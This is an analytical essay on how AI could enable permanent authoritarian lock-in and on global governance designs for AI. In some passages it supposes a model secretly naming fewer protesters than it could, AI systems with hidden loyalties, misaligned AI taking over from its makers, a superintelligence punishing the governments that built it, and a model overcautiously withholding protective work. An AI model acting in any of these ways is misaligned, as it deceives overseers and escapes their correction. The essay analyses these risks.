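The first step is to store the goals without loss. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought of a new situation. A stored AI mind, or a digital copy of a human one, could simply answer. Copies protect the record from damage. Suppose that each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption before the next check, that the copies fail independently, and that the institution trusts whatever the majority contain:

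| Copies | Chance that most are corrupt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 9 | about 1 in 80 million |

The second step is harder, because an AI system can store its goals perfectly and still interpret them differently as it learns. Extra copies give little protection, since an argument that persuades one may persuade them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, and have less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more. It could also stop its systems from thinking about troublesome ideas. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy or technology to prevent new questions from arising.

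The third step is to stop anyone from interfering. The institution would need overwhelming military and economic strength, and machines to do all the work it depended on. It could then concentrate on preventing weapons of mass destruction, rival powers, and departures into space, where people might build a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think such a regime would have little reason to censor people, because nothing they did would threaten it.

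A ruler could arrange all this in stages. The institution could aim to last a few decades, then use that time to secure its position for a few centuries. There might be no single moment when citizens could see that they were losing their last chance to object.

The report acknowledges that the second step is the weakest, and that nobody can yet identify every way an AI system's goals might drift. It makes its most confident claims about a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation. A dictator who only wants the regime to survive may accept that stagnation.

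### Which change closes which exit

Caplan's argument depends on a world government but requires no new technology. The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on a few people controlling obedient AI, which could happen without a world government. *AGI and Lock-in* requires AGI with reliably stable goals and an institution that no outsider can challenge. The table shows how each change would affect each exit if its premises held.

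| Exit | Global rule alone | Advanced AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | Closed | Open, unless AI gives the regime a decisive lead | Closed |
| Outside example | Only history and imagination remain | Weaker, because the regime can filter what people see | Nearly closed |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Open | Closed once machines do nearly all the work | Closed |
| Mass revolt | Open | Harder to start and much harder to win | Closed if the regime no longer needs the population |
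| Elite split | Open | Limited to the people who control the AI | Limited to the same people |
| Succession | Open, but successors know no freer country | Closed only if the ruler hands power to an AI | Closed on the same condition |
| Reform from above | Open, with less pressure to reform | Open while humans can change the AI's goals | Open on the same condition |

In the middle two columns, where only one of the changes has happened, a government could still lose power, though in different ways. A world government with human soldiers could lose their support. A single state with an automated army would still face other states, which might have automated armies too. Only both changes together would rule out foreign defeat, refusal by soldiers and revolt.

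Even then, lock-in can fail if the rulers keep humans in charge, because humans can quarrel, die or change their minds. A dictator can avoid this by appointing an AI as permanent successor, but that means giving up power to something nobody can later correct, and few dictators have trusted any successor that much.

### Gaps in what rulers know

Dictators often know little about their own countries, because frightened people hide their opinions and officials hide bad news. AI could help with the second problem. An official might hide a poor harvest to protect his career, but an AI system reporting on the harvest would have no such reason. It could still hide bad news if its developers had trained it to please the ruler.

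AI helps less with controlling the population. In the working paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Eddie Yang tested how well AI could learn to censor from Chinese data. Models learn from what people write, and people who fear punishment write less of what they think. The more repression there had been, the less accurate the models became. Their accuracy fell further during crises, when people suddenly began to speak their minds. Adding more data of the same kind did little to fix this.

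Data from freer countries improved the censorship. A national dictatorship can learn what dissent looks like from foreigners who express it openly, but a global one would have no such foreigners. In this respect, AI would be less useful to a global dictatorship than to a national one.

Ignorance of people's opinions is most dangerous to a regime that still needs their cooperation. If *AGI and Lock-in* is right about a fully automated regime, its ruler could misjudge everyone's opinions and be in no danger. A regime's poor information therefore protects people mainly before automation is complete.

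### Contests for control of the AI

If one person commands an automated army, that person's allies lose the threat of rebellion that Svolik describes. Generals and party bosses can foresee this, so they have a strong reason to stop any colleague from gaining sole control, and they have to act before the machines are ready. If they succeed, a council might share control and require several members to approve important orders. The regime would remain oppressive, but its leaders could still split.

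A dictator also depends on whoever trains and updates the AI systems. Davidson and colleagues worry that a company executive or an official could use secret loyalties in these systems against a democracy, but the same method would work against a dictator. An engineer who hid an instruction in the army's software could take over every unit at once, whereas a plotter in a human army has to win over one commander after another. Fewer people could stage a coup, but each of them might find it easier.

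Hackers are a related danger. Of the threats from outside the institution, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do worldwide damage if power is centralised.

None of these contests would necessarily benefit ordinary people. Whoever won a fight over the AI would inherit the same machines, much as the founder of a new Chinese dynasty inherited the office of emperor.

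### Imperfect obedience and catastrophe

A ruler who replaces people with machines avoids refusals only if the machines reliably do what the ruler wants. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that humanity knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling people. If a ruler orders a model to pick out protesters for arrest, and its developer has trained it to behave ethically, the model might refuse openly. It might also secretly name fewer protesters than it could.

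Such a model would be a little like a soldier who aims to miss. The possibility gives some hope that refusal would survive automation.

AI systems' refusal to help with repression is a weak safeguard, because a ruler could keep whichever systems obeyed and might train new ones to comply. Even if a model named only half the protesters, many people would still go to prison. A model might also misjudge what is harmful and hold back on work that protects the public.

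Hidden disobedience would also be dangerous. If a dictator's engineers could not tell when a model was holding back, they might also miss one that was pursuing its own aims, and the dictator would have given these systems weapons. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable systems and nobody works out how to give AI the goals its makers intend. In that case, an AI-dependent tyranny would end with all of humanity, including the tyranny's rulers, permanently losing power.

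Even a small yearly risk would matter to a regime that hoped to last for millennia. If the chance of losing control of the AI were a constant 0.1 percent a year, the chance of losing it within a thousand years would be 63 percent. For most tyrannies in history, a high risk of collapse was good for the people who came after, but a high risk of losing control of the AI would make a second disaster likely to follow the tyranny.

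The risk of losing control of AI would probably be greatest during the race for power. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a ruler who already dominated the world could be careful, because AI systems of human ability would be enough, they would not have to compete with anyone else's, and the ruler could spend years examining them. Someone still racing for power has none of these advantages and may give poorly tested AI control of weapons to win. If a ruler survived the race and then spent decades making the systems reliable, the risk of losing control would fall, but the regime would become harder to remove.

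Reducing one risk therefore does not always increase the other. An authority that halted all AGI development, including its own, would reduce catastrophe risk and also deny itself automated soldiers and an immortal successor. It would have to govern through people, who could desert it. An authority that built AGI while forbidding it to everyone else would have both AGI and global reach. MIRI's *Off Switch and Halt* scenario resembles the first arrangement, and its *US National Project* resembles the second. But an authority could secretly move from the first to the second unless outsiders could inspect its data centres.

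## Confederal designs

An authority that had promised to halt AI development could secretly break the promise unless outsiders could inspect its data centres. A confederal design preserves such outsiders, because every member keeps its own government, its own army and the right to leave. People mistreated by one government could still flee to another. It is much less clear that a confederation could stop a determined state from building dangerous AI.

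The members would first decide what to pool. They might share only information, such as a register of advanced chips, or they might pool the dangerous work itself by allowing only a joint laboratory to train models above a certain size. They would then decide who inspects. International staff could do it, or members could inspect one another's data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile bases from 1988.

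If inspectors found a violation, the common body could publish it and suspend the violator's privileges. Harsher penalties would be up to the members, who could stop selling the violator chips, cut off its trade or, at the extreme, attack the forbidden project. Punishing a large country also hurts the countries that do it, so each member would rather leave it to the others.

### Why institutions outlive their founders

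The United States set up most of the world's economic institutions after 1945, when its economy was by far the largest. By the 1970s its lead had shrunk, and many scholars expected the rules on trade and money to collapse without a dominant power to uphold them. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane explained why the rules had largely survived. Governments that want to cooperate need to know whether others are keeping their promises and need somewhere to settle disputes, and institutions meet both needs. Because institutions are easier to maintain than to create, self-interested states keep them going after the founder weakens. Intelsat, a satellite consortium, survived the end of American control in this way.

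The argument depends on the states facing the same choice every year. Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement and 1 a year once it has collapsed. A state that cheats while the other complies gains 5 that year, and then the agreement collapses for good. Compared with complying, the cheating state gains 2 more in the first year but 2 less in every later year. A state will therefore keep the agreement if it values each year at least half as much as the year before.

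Keohane's reasoning assumes that states deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate later against a cheater, but cheating on an AI agreement might end that repetition. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn international anarchy into hierarchy. Such a state would not have to fear later retaliation. Keohane's reasoning therefore supports agreements on testing standards and incident reports better than it supports a ban on a project that might give one state such a lead.

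His institutions last because members find them useful. Members who no longer do can leave, so the institutions are not an example of lock-in.

### Deudney's third arrangement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has the most developed theory of how states could be secure without a ruler above them. His *Bounding Power* (2007) draws on a tradition of republican thinkers that includes the founders of the United States. They feared both anarchy, which exposes people to being killed by their neighbours, and hierarchy, which exposes them to being killed by their own government. Deudney calls an arrangement *negarchy* if the parties restrain one another so that none can attack or command the rest.

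People need more restraint when they can hurt one another more easily. When oceans and slow ships kept states apart, many could live in reasonable safety without a common government. Deudney argues that nuclear missiles ended this safety, and that anarchy among states is now about as dangerous as anarchy among individuals living side by side.

His main historical model is the American union from 1787 until the Civil War. The states had their own militias, the central government had a very small army, and the constitution divided power both within the central government and between it and the states.

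Deudney's article *Going Critical* (2019) applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) summarises his remedy as demobilising, separating and slowing down the means of destruction. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. For example, states might store warheads far from their missiles, lock them up and give the keys to different parties. A launch would then take weeks, and everyone would see the preparations. Deudney wants even the strongest countries to rely on this arrangement for their safety.

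The same principle could apply to AI. Chips in a monitored data centre could require digital keys from several governments before starting a large training run. No government could then train a dangerous model alone or use the common body to train one for itself.

Deudney also denies that a world government would have to resemble a large nation-state. Modern states have armies, secrecy and fast chains of command partly because they face foreign enemies. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out these features, and it would then lack the means of oppression from the start.

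Campbell Craig, a historian of the nuclear age, doubts that powerful states would accept Deudney's order. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he argues that limited government and divided powers are an American way of organising politics, so illiberal nuclear powers would see the order as American rule and refuse to join. He also thinks that a body without a monopoly on weapons of war could not make a nuclear-armed state obey, and that a conflict between the two would end in war or the body's collapse.

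The second objection applies directly to AI. The first does not fit the situation in 2026 well, because the United States, not China, has rejected global governance of AI. China might still refuse once inspectors asked to enter its military data centres.

### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US State Department commissioned, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do only harmless atomic work themselves. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants on theirs and time to respond.

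The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still held atomic bombs. Craig thinks Stalin would never have agreed. The Americans also lost confidence after a radio reporter revealed in February 1946 that Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. President Truman and his advisers feared giving up the bomb only to find that the Soviets had secretly built one.

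Truman then sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the UN with a tougher version. The United States would hand over nothing until a thorough inspection system was in place. The Security Council would punish any country with an atomic project, and no member could veto the punishment. But the Soviet Union already had a project, and each government knew that the other knew about it. By accepting, Stalin would have invited a punishment he could not block. The Soviets proposed instead that everyone destroy their bombs first and keep the veto. They abstained when the American plan came to a vote in December 1946, and tested their own bomb in 1949.

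According to Craig, neither government would disarm without complete certainty that the other had. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" too weak. Craig concludes that only an authoritative world state could provide that certainty.

One negotiation is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since it took place during a spy scandal, when the two governments had just begun to distrust each other. Later arms treaties between the same two powers succeeded partly because they required less than complete disarmament. A country with thousands of warheads has little to fear from ten that its rival has hidden, so neither side needed perfect inspection. An AI agreement might work similarly if it left every major power with strong AI and banned only more powerful systems. It would fail if a single hidden project could overturn the balance of power, as many people expect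 superintelligence could.

### What nuclear inspection has achieved

The nuclear regime that states built is confederal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspectors but no troops. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and all other members promised never to acquire any. A member may leave with three months' notice.

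IAEA inspectors check whether a "significant quantity" of nuclear material is missing. This is roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

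The IAEA's board has reported six members to the Security Council for breaking their inspection agreements:

| State | Year reported | How the secret came out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections after its defeat in the Gulf War | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported what Ceaușescu's had done | The matter ended there |
| North Korea | 1993 | IAEA measurements contradicted its declaration | It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
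| Libya | 2004 | It confessed after Western spies had traced its suppliers | It gave up its equipment |
| Iran | 2006 | An exile group revealed hidden sites in 2002 | It accepted limits in 2015, the United States left that deal in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed its sites in 2025 |
| Syria | 2011 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007 | It is not known to have built another |

Only one of the six countries, North Korea, was first exposed by the IAEA's routine inspections, and it is the only one known to have built a bomb. The world had 13 years to act between the IAEA's report and North Korea's first nuclear test. China could have vetoed sanctions, and the Security Council at first only asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Better sensors would not have solved this problem, because the members already knew enough to act.

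The other five cases are more encouraging, although much of the detection came through war, spies, exiles and a revolution. States have also improved inspection since the Iraq case. An additional protocol from 1997, which most members have accepted, gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples.

The treaty is only one reason there are so few nuclear powers. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned bomb programmes in large part because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Craig adds that fear of retaliation has kept nuclear states from using their weapons, and that no institution could have stopped them from doing so. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, acknowledges that arms control between the great powers has been breaking down since about 2000, partly because the United States withdrew from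 several landmark treaties. He blames states for failing to persist with measures that worked, but a confederal regime needs its strongest members to persist and has no way to make them stay.

North Korea is the only state to have broken out from inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 56 years. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, because the world can survive a North Korean bomb, but it would be a poor one for a technology that could cause catastrophe with the first breakout. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakout would be 1.8 percent in a year and 30 percent in 20 years. A single event is too little to support a real estimate, but it illustrates how much better an AI regime might have to perform.

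### What inspectors of AI would look for

Inspectors need to agree on what counts as a violation, as well as have the technical means to verify compliance. AI has no accepted threshold equivalent to 8 kilograms of plutonium. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. A breakthrough in a laboratory may also leave no trace outside it, whereas a nuclear test can be detected from ground vibrations thousands of kilometres away.

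Even developers have trouble predicting what a model will be able to do. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, notes that they cannot tell in advance how good their next system will be at finding software flaws, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. A model that passed inspection might therefore become dangerous within a few months, without another large training run.

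Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a government could not easily hide them underground. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI could help to monitor arms agreements. A state might let an AI system examine its secret work and report only whether the state had broken the rules, which no human inspector could do without learning the secrets. However, both sides would have to trust the system at a time when the trustworthiness of AI was in dispute.

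How good inspection has to be also depends on how much governments fear the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing serves their own interests. A simpler invented example shows how such a threshold works. Suppose a government values world dominance at 1, a shared pause at 0.6, the result of others catching and stopping it at 0.2, and losing control of its AI at 0. If *p* is the chance that its secret project escapes control and *d* the chance that others stop the project first, cheating is worth

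0.2*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)

The government keeps the agreement if this comes to less than 0.6:

| Chance it sees of losing control (*p*) | Chance of others stopping it that is enough to deter it (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 0% |

A government that fears its own AI therefore needs little policing, and evidence about loss of control could partly replace enforcement. But these figures are for a potential cheater. A state deciding whether to trust the agreement could lose everything if its rival sees less danger and takes the risk of cheating, which is why the Joint Chiefs were unhappy with 99 percent.

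### What became of earlier confederations

A confederation could also turn into something stronger. These four have all faced that pressure:

| Confederation | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Confederation | 1291–1798, 1815–1848 | French conquest, restoration, then a federal state after a short civil war |
| Dutch Republic | 1579–1795 | French invasion and revolution, then a unitary state |
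| United States under the Articles of Confederation | 1781–1789 | A federal state by agreement |
| European Union and its predecessors | Since 1952 | Still in being, with more common powers and 27 members instead of the original six |

Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax, and the states often did not pay. Amendments required all 13 states to agree, so Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block an import duty in 1782. Congress had trouble paying its soldiers and its foreign debts. The rule that no state could lose its veto without consenting lasted eight years. In 1787 a convention called to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead, and declared that nine states could bring it into force.

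The Dutch Republic lasted for two centuries with much the same weakness. Its provinces had to agree unanimously on war, peace and new taxes, but Holland paid more than half of the common costs and could often get its way, which made the confederation partly a hegemony. France overran the republic in 1795, and the constitution of 1798 abolished the provinces' independence.

French troops also imposed a centralised republic on Switzerland in 1798. When they withdrew in 1802, the cantons rebelled, and Napoleon restored much of their independence the following year. The cantons had kept enough of their own institutions and arms to reverse the change. In 1847, after seven Catholic cantons had formed a separate alliance, the majority defeated them in a war that lasted less than a month and killed around a hundred people. The constitution of 1848 gave the federal government control of customs and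 foreign policy but left the cantons a great deal of power.

The EU has centralised without a war. Its law overrides national law in the areas it covers, and its governments take many decisions by majority. It can also punish members without using force. In 2021 its court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day in a dispute over the independence of judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. An AI body might have similar leverage if it controlled members' access to chips. But Britain left the EU in 2020 and nobody tried to stop it. A country that thought its survival was at stake would probably ignore a fine.

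None of the four split permanently into separate states, but they are famous partly because they lasted. Senegal and the Gambia peacefully dissolved their confederation in 1989 after seven years, and the union of Serbia and Montenegro ended peacefully in 2006 after three.

Confederations therefore tend to centralise when they cannot fund or enforce what their members need, usually when a foreign enemy is close by. A worldwide confederation would have no foreign enemy, but a frightening AI accident might have the same effect. The United States and Switzerland both became federations in which voters can remove the government, so centralisation was not in itself tyranny. But it did make leaving harder. When eleven American states tried to secede in 1860 and 1861, the federal government defeated them.

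Those states left to protect slavery, and their case shows a drawback of confederal designs. A member's right to govern itself protects its government as well as its people. A confederation makes a single global tyranny less likely, but it does not interfere with national ones. A state like North Korea could be a member in good standing as long as it reported its chips.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

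States might also restrain one another without a common body. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state were building an AI capable of dominating a rival great power, the rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

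A state would escalate its responses in steps. It might begin by covertly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The threat of escalation is meant to keep any state from reaching the most severe steps. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their readiness to act widely known, keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, open projects to verification, and eventually build joint off-switches. They mainly want to deter fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors.

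Critics doubt that states could detect a rival's progress in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that monitoring this progress is harder than the deterrence plan assumes. MIRI's Abecassis adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. He also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspection.

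Sabotage may also achieve too little, because a developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment plant, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, yet both kept advancing. He would therefore set the limit much earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of chips, where rivals can see a violation and stop it.

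Security is another difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a laboratory's defences would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to get in.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that a state that fears a rival's superintelligence will consider an attack whether or not anyone has named the policy, and that agreed steps are better than panic. They think automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say limits can be vague and still deter, as with American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject the approach and doubt that either side could gain a decisive lead when China and the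 United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

The reply convincingly describes what frightened governments would do, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect stability. MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on its spies' judgement about a laboratory, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack that everyone can see. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which included bombing.

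Both sides agree that a deterrence regime could not last. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it would hold for some years, until states could move to verified agreements. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to be temporary because better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous projects easier. They also warn that states under such a regime would want AI that strongly favours its owner and polices rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

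Other strategists want to make a rival's lead less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for making a country able to withstand a rival's breakthrough, so that it has less reason to strike first. These ideas help against a hostile state, but this kind of resilience does not stop a reckless developer from losing control of its AI.

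MAIM carries little risk of a single global tyranny because it works only while several powers can cripple one another's projects. But it would treat countries unequally, since a state without strong cyber forces or missiles would have no say in what the others built.

### Manheim's pact against lone defection

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), the researcher David Manheim suggests that a future superintelligence could enforce AI agreements. He asks governments, companies and the public to declare in advance that anyone who breaks such an agreement should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence would learn of the declaration, probably from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it would refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, and might punish them.

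The proposal costs almost nothing and needs no inspectors. In the example above, a government that saw a 10 percent chance of losing control would cheat unless others had at least a 43 percent chance of stopping it. If it also saw a 25 percent chance that its own AI would deny it the prize, a 16 percent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it.

A cheater would try to build an AI that was loyal to the cheater and disregarded treaties. Manheim argues that this would be self-defeating, because nobody could safely trust a system that disregards promises. A confident dictator may disagree. Manheim claims only that the pact would shift incentives "at least marginally" and says it is not sufficient for safety.

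The pact also fits poorly among confederal designs. An AI able to punish the government that made it would have no equal, and if it enforced treaties on everyone, it would be a singleton. The pact is useful as a threat, but people concerned about lock-in have reason to hope that no AI has to carry it out.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is preparing the next attempt at an agreement. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, gives the planned deal a name, the Manchester Compact, and sets out four aims:

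- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement mentions no inspectorate with a right of entry, no limit on training and no penalty. Here is how the proposal compares with the other designs:

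| Design | What states pool | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | Standards and information | Independent experts | Nothing specified |
| Manheim's pact | A public promise | Whoever discovers the cheating | Others, perhaps including the AI, take away the gains |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Inspection of nuclear material | International inspectors | A report to the Security Council, where five states have a veto |
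| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Nothing at first | Rivals' spies | Sabotage |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report | Mines and all dangerous plants | The authority that runs them | The members decide, after a warning |
| Baruch Plan | The same | The same | Security Council punishment without a veto |

The Compact is at the weak end. It is slightly less demanding than the Finnish-led call of September, which at least raised the idea of an institution to enable verification. It may stay weak because the G20 usually decides by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules in every such negotiation. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, gave up most legal obligations so that the United States could join, but the country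 later withdrew.

A modest treaty can take effect sooner. Cihon and colleagues note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier example, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one before a treaty that slow took effect. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a bad central institution can be worse than none, because it blocks better ones.

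Standards could still prepare for firmer arrangements such as inspections, which cannot work until governments agree on what an incident is and how to test for a dangerous ability. The British AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. However, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks drag on, British developers will be covered by neither an agreement nor a dedicated law in the meantime. The Compact as announced would give governments no new means of oppressing anyone or of stopping a state that refused to cooperate.

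## Hegemonic designs

In a hegemonic design, one state, or a coalition it leads, is so much stronger than all other states that it could, without anyone's permission, stop any government that refused every agreement. The United States is the likeliest leader today because the main designers of AI chips and most of the leading AI companies are American.

The leader's gentlest tool is control over the supply of chips. Making an advanced AI chip usually takes an American design, Dutch lithography machines and a Taiwanese factory, so a few governments acting together can decide who is able to train large models. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered many foreign products made with American technology, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023. Such controls may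 only delay the target, because they give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

A lead in AI itself would give a state more control. A state with far better AI than its rivals might find their hidden projects, break into their computers and build weapons they could not defend against. It could also rent out its models cheaply to countries that agreed not to train their own. As a last resort it could use force, although bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous.

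In a hegemonic design, the leader polices every AI developer except its own, and nobody else could police those. Because the leader's own developers would probably be the first to build a dangerous system, the design reduces catastrophe risk only if the leader also restrains itself.

### Why other states might accept a leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the Great Depression on the lack of a leader. He argued that a stable world economy needs one country that lends to others in a crisis and keeps buying their goods. Britain had done this before the First World War but was too weak to do it afterwards, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. Small countries have little reason to do it, since they benefit from stability anyway, but a very large country may gain enough from stability to pay for it alone.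 By the same reasoning, a dominant AI power might pay for safety research and inspections that protect everybody.

In Robert Gilpin's less generous account, *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), states seek dominance because they benefit from it. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) summarizes his reasons: better transport, communications and weapons make distant territory cheaper to hold, and in farming societies more land meant more wealth and power. In time, the costs of dominance rise and rivals copy the dominant state's methods, which weakens it. A great war often determines which state replaces it.

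AI could interrupt this cycle. A leader that kept powerful AI away from reckless states would also keep it from its competitors, so the better it prevented catastrophe, the longer its dominance might last.

Dominant states have sometimes limited their own power. John Ikenberry explains why in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war could try to dominate the others, but overcoming their resistance would use up its resources. It can instead join institutions that restrict how it uses its power, and in return weaker states accept its leadership. It also hopes the institutions will keep serving its interests after its lead shrinks. The United States made this kind of bargain in the 1940s through NATO and the new economic institutions.

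The bargain appeals to a leading state that expects to decline and needs willing partners. A state with superintelligence might expect no decline and need no partners, so Ikenberry's reasoning is less reassuring about AI than about ordinary power. It applies best before the decisive systems exist, when the leading state still needs other countries' chips, money and researchers.

### Whether any state could dominate the world

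The political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks no country, including the United States, can achieve global hegemony. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, published in The National Interest, he gives two main reasons: distant great powers are very hard to conquer, especially across an ocean, and nationalism makes a hostile population extremely difficult to rule. He thinks a state can at most hope to dominate its own region. His book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) makes an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority, meaning one that could destroy its rivals without suffering retaliation.

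Jebari and Adler reply that technology has weakened the barrier of distance. The British Empire came closest to global hegemony, but it could not impose its will on major powers far from Europe. Since then, states have acquired nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons. Jebari and Adler expect the barrier to weaken further.

This answers the objection about oceans better than the one about nationalism. A drone can destroy a data centre on another continent, but it can't make the people there accept foreign rule. However, a state that wanted only to prevent dangerous training runs would not have to rule them. Mearsheimer's argument is therefore stronger against a world empire than against a hegemony limited to AI. Nuclear retaliation is a serious obstacle to both.

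The United States has already tested what a large lead over other states can achieve. The Soviet Union's collapse left it the only superpower, a position that Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, call unprecedented in the modern era. *Unrest Assured* (2011) describes the dispute over how long this would last. Kenneth Waltz expected new great powers to restore the balance soon, and Wohlforth replied in 1999 that the American lead was large enough to last for decades. More recently, a Cato Institute commentary replied to Wohlforth that China now constrains the United States so much that the world no longer has a single dominant power. It also doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war between the two countries.

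Even at its strongest, the United States could not control dangerous technology everywhere. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. A hegemon that policed AI would have to do considerably better, which would require either a greater lead than the United States had or chips that are easier to control than uranium.

### How often one power has won

Waltz thought that when one state threatens to dominate the others, they combine against it or build up their own strength, which restores a balance. He believed this had happened throughout history, but nearly all the evidence came from modern Europe. Nine scholars tested the claim on older and non-European cases and published the results in *The Balance of Power in World History* and the article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

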